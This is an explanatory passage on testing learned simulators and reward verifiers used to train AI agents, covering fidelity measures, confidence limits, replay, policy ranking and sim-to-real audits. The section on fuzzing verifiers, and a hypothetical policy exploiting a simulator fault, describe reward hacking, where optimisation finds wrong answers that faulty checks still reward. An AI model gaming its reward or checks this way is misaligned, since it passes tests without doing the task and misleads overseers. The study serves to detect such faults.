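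The result depends on how the tester compares the two environments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, altered correct observations in two ways. The first removed details that didn't matter to the agent, and the second removed the object it needed for its next action, such as the product it was about to buy. The second was more harmful, but BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, scored it higher (0.97, against 0.86 for the first) because it changed fewer words. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also scored the second higher (0.82 against 0.47).

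Huang and colleagues propose a measure based on the agent's behaviour. A fixed language model calculates how likely the next recorded action is, once after the real observation and once after the predicted one. A prediction scores higher when the two likelihoods are closer. The harmless alteration scored 0.76 and the harmful one 0.10.

Checking single steps can also miss errors that grow over many steps. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh trained some versions of the network on their own predictions, eight steps at a time, and others only on true previous states. The versions trained on true states had 10% less error one step ahead but five times as much error after 368 steps, or about seven seconds of walking. If agents will train in 100-step simulated episodes,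 the tester should therefore run the simulator on its own predictions for 100 steps and compare the whole run with the recording.

### What 300 correct predictions establish

Suppose a tester checks 300 randomly chosen transitions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. After n checks without an error, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

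This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but consecutive steps from a few episodes are not. Singh reports making this mistake at first, by treating 3,200 overlapping stretches of a recording as independent when it contained only four independent ones.

A random sample may also contain few of the events that matter most. If one transition in 200 opens the corridor's door, there is a 22% chance that 300 random checks will include no door openings. A designer can avoid this by checking a separate sample of each important type of event, such as reported successes.

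The limit applies only to the behaviour that produced the sample. In the faulty corridor simulator, for example, checking an agent that always fetches the key would never reveal that the door opens without it. The designer therefore has to repeat the checks on the current policy throughout training.

Repeated checks need larger samples. If a designer runs ten independent rounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the ten limits is wrong can be as high as 40%. Being 95% confident in all ten takes about 530 error-free checks per round. A rule that picks suspicious episodes, like the one Mao and colleagues used in WebShop, may find more errors for the same effort, but the designer can't calculate this limit from the episodes it picks because they aren't a random sample.

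### Replaying simulated actions

*From Word to World* calculates its consistency ratio from a replay test, but the ratio compares only overall success rates. Huang and colleagues use a pairwise ratio instead. They take the tasks that the agent completes in the real environment and measure the fraction in which its actions from the simulation also succeed when replayed. If an agent completes tasks 1 to 50 in the real environment and its replayed actions complete tasks 51 to 100, the ordinary ratio is 1 and the pairwise ratio is 0.

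On 200 WebShop tasks, the pairwise ratio for the simulator from *From Word to World* was 0.35 with the small agent Qwen3-8B and 0.76 with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues then trained the simulator further, using their behaviour measure as the reward. The ratios rose to 0.48 and 0.84, but with GPT-5 the ratio rose by only 0.01. Exact-match accuracy on held-out transitions hardly changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%, so testing that alone would have missed the improvement. Qwen3-8B gained the most, perhaps partly because it also supplied the likelihoods for the training reward.

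Replay is easy with software that can restore an earlier state, and much harder in a kitchen or a hospital. If the real environment involves chance, a plausible simulated episode can fail when replayed, so the tester needs to replay it several times. Replay also reveals little about actions the agent avoided. If a simulated shop rejects a valid discount code, the agent will pay the full price, and the replayed purchase will succeed without exposing the error.

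### Ranking a set of policies

A simulator with inaccurate success rates can still help a designer choose between policies if it ranks them correctly. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. Each policy gets one rank from its real score and another from its simulated score, and d is the difference between the two. For N policies without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (N × (N² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives an invented example with five policies.

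| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 70% | 69% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 55% | 50% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 40% | 35% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 20% | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. A designer who trusted the simulator would choose B and get a real success rate 10 percentage points lower. If the simulator had swapped D and E instead, ρ would also be 0.9, but the designer would choose the right policy.

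*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends also reporting the mean maximum rank violation, which accounts for the size of the mistakes. For each policy, the tester finds the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all policies. The result is 4 percentage points for the table and 8 for the version with D and E swapped. Neither measure directly shows whether the simulator ranks the best policy first, so a designer should also check the top of the ranking.

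A correlation from so few policies can be luck. A random order of five policies gives a ρ of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and a random order of three is completely right one time in six.

WorldGym is a simulator built for ranking robot policies. A video model predicts what the robot's camera will see after each action, and a vision-language model judges whether the task succeeded. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) describe an early version that took five days to train on two A100 graphics processors. They tested it against LIBERO, the physics simulator that also stood in for the real environment in the WoVR experiments. When they added three levels of noise to a policy's actions, its success rates in LIBERO were 9%, 6% and 0%. In the video model they were 50%, 28% and 12%, which is the right order, but every figure is far too high.

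The same video model underestimated the policy without noise, which succeeded about two-thirds of the time in LIBERO but 42% of the time in the video model, averaged over four groups of tasks. This score was slightly below that of a noisy copy that nearly always failed in LIBERO. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of that order, but the scores gave a designer no reason to prefer the good policy. The video model underestimated the success of familiar behaviour and overestimated that of unfamiliar behaviour, which is a dangerous combination for training.

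In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues tested a later version against real robots. Policies' success rates in the model correlated highly with their real ones, and the model correctly ranked policies of different versions and sizes. Other video models have done less well. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three robot policies inside five of them and found that, in one setting, some ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real result.

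A simulated environment's results can also correlate highly with the real ones while misranking the best policy. In *PrimeSim* (2026), two video models ranked eight policies, again with LIBERO as the reference. One put all eight in the right order. The other had a correlation of 0.90 but gave the best policy a success rate of 66.7% instead of 85.0%, which placed it below the second- and third-best.

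Ranking policies in a running simulator takes few resources compared with real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that evaluating eight policies took 100 hours of processing on H100 chips. Confirming the ranking still requires real scores. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a method called SureSim reduces the number of real trials by combining many simulated trials with a few run both in simulation and in reality. It produces a confidence interval for the real success rate. Where simulated outcomes predicted real ones poorly, the extra simulated trials did not narrow the interval.

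A simulator that ranks existing policies well may still be unsafe to train in. Suppose training produces a policy F that exploits a fault in the simulator, so it succeeds 95% of the time there and never in reality. Adding F to the table lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.09. The fault existed before F did, but the first five policies did not expose it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

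### Training in the simulator and testing outside it

The most direct test is to train a policy in the simulator and then measure how well it works in the real environment. *World-Gymnast* (2026) took a policy that had already learned from recorded demonstrations and trained it further inside a video model. On real robots, the resulting policy did substantially better than one trained only to imitate demonstrations.

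This test is expensive, and Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator, completed in November 2026, investigated which cheaper checks predict its result. The simulator, the Robotic World Model, is a neural dynamics model, not a language model. It predicts 45 measurements of the robot's body and joints 50 times per simulated second. Singh had no robot and so used a hand-built physics model in place of the real environment. In the physics model, the robot fell in only one of 80 episodes when controlled by the policy that the simulator's developers released.

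Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model and saved copies after different amounts of training. Before training any policies in these copies, Singh registered the rules for choosing which copies to test, the main comparisons, and the results that would settle them. Singh then trained 40 policies, two or three in each of 18 copies. This took 53 hours on a 2017 laptop.

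A walking score measured how well each policy followed speed commands without falling. The developers' policy scored 0.94, and standing still scored 0.07. Singh counted any policy scoring below 0.15 as a failure, and a copy failed if at least two of its policies failed.

All 18 copies predicted the physics model's motion more accurately than the released simulator, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them failed, while the two policies trained in the released simulator scored about 0.6. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to make a copy fail. The three copies with the lowest eight-step error all failed, so that error would have been a poor way to choose a copy.

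Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a better guide than eight-step error. Singh recorded how well the policy followed its commands and how much the simulator's five sets of predictions disagreed with one another. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the walking scores of policies trained in the simulators, compared with about −0.4 for low eight-step error.

This was a secondary result. The registered primary comparisons tested two other checks and were inconclusive. The ranking covered only the released simulator and its 18 copies. Both signals may mostly reflect how far fine-tuning had moved a copy from the original, and if so, they might not work on unrelated simulators. The check also needs a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

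An earlier part of the audit shows one way an accurate simulator can train bad policies. Singh built three simulators from scratch using a 200-second recording of walking that contained no falls. The policies trained in them fell in every test episode, although they had earned more simulated reward than a policy trained in the released simulator. In simulation, these policies reached states and gave commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. The simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. These simulators were not the fine-tuned copies, so the same drift away from the training data may not explain why the copies failed.

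Even this test needs a good measure of how policies perform in the real environment. Singh first scored policies with the reward from the training code, and two badly damaged simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine because the policies trained in them stood still and never fell. A poor score can also be hard to interpret, because the cause may be the learning algorithm or too little training rather than the simulator.

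### Fuzzing the success check

A useful way to test a success check is to fuzz it, which means giving it many unusual inputs to find some that it handles wrongly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers, the programs that check a language model's answers and assign its reward during training.

Ray planted common programming mistakes in three kinds of verifier. The faulty mathematics verifiers accepted a number that looked right anywhere in the response or ignored contradictory answers. The faulty verifiers for software requests checked that the required fields were present but not that their contents were correct. The faulty code verifiers ran too few tests or accepted printed text as proof that a program worked. The fuzzer generated many kinds of wrong answers, and the faulty verifiers accepted 83% of them in mathematics, 87% for software requests and 56% for code.

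Simple optimisation found these faults quickly. Within two attempts, a search with access only to the rewards found a wrong answer that earned reward in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for software requests. Within four attempts, it succeeded in every trial. A basic reinforcement-learning algorithm reached an average reward of 0.97 on the mathematics tasks, but a stricter verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. When the stricter verifier supplied the reward, the search found no exploits.

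These figures don't estimate how often a language model would find such faults in training. Both methods chose from a prepared set of answer templates that included exploits, and Ray did not train a neural network. The stricter verifiers were also designed to catch the planted mistakes, so their perfect record is unsurprising. The most useful output for a designer is the list of answers that one verifier accepts and the other rejects, because each one points to a possible fault.

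### When there is no real system

Without a real system, a designer can still check a simulator against facts that must be true. In the corridor, the agent is always in one of five cells, the key is in exactly one place, and no single action moves the agent two cells. A program can check these invariants at every step. Singh tested a similar rule for ANYmal D, that predicted joint angles should change as the predicted joint speeds imply. Across 97 simulators, the size of the violations had a rank correlation of 0.95 with prediction error 100 steps ahead. However, an alarm based on such rules did no better than chance at spotting individual bad steps. A simulator can obey every listed rule and still be wrong, for example if nobody lists the rule that the door needs a key.

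Constructed counterexamples, like those in the acceptance tests for generated code, can test particular rules, such as what happens when the agent tries the door without the key. The cases should include any exploits found in earlier versions, and the expected results should not come from the model that wrote the environment.

Another option is to build the environment twice from the same description and investigate wherever the two versions disagree. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with workplaces that have no public test environment, such as an emergency department. It tested eight agents in workplaces simulated by three language models. The agents' average success rate was 68% when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29% with GPT-5.2. In 24 of the 28 pairs of agents, the same agent did better with both the Gemini and Qwen simulators.

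Comparing the transcripts showed some of the reasons for GPT-5.2's low figure. It had invented two empty hospital rooms, left a specialist off a staff list, and refused a product return because the deadline had passed. Hu and colleagues count all three as simulator errors. The last is debatable, because the order record gave a 30-day return period and the simulators may have assumed different dates. Disagreement can therefore come from a gap in the description as well as from a simulator's mistake. The comparison also favoured Gemini, because Hu and colleagues had used it to create the tasks and confirm that agents could complete them.

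Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with the real environment, since simulators may share the same error. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle emotional conversations, simulated users with models from two families. Two of the tested models ranked in the middle with both simulators but came first and second when people judged the conversations.

When a simulator plays a customer, having real people attempt the same tasks can reveal errors that several simulators share. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less often when something went wrong, so an agent could do well with them and still struggle with real customers.

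For a specialised environment, an expert can review a random sample of transitions and the episodes that earned the most reward. The expert should write down what should happen before seeing the simulator's prediction, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. They also need to see the stored state, since the simulator can reply correctly but update the state wrongly. If the expert finds no errors in 300 random transitions, the 1% limit applies to how often the simulator disagrees with the expert, who may also be wrong about a system that nobody has built yet.
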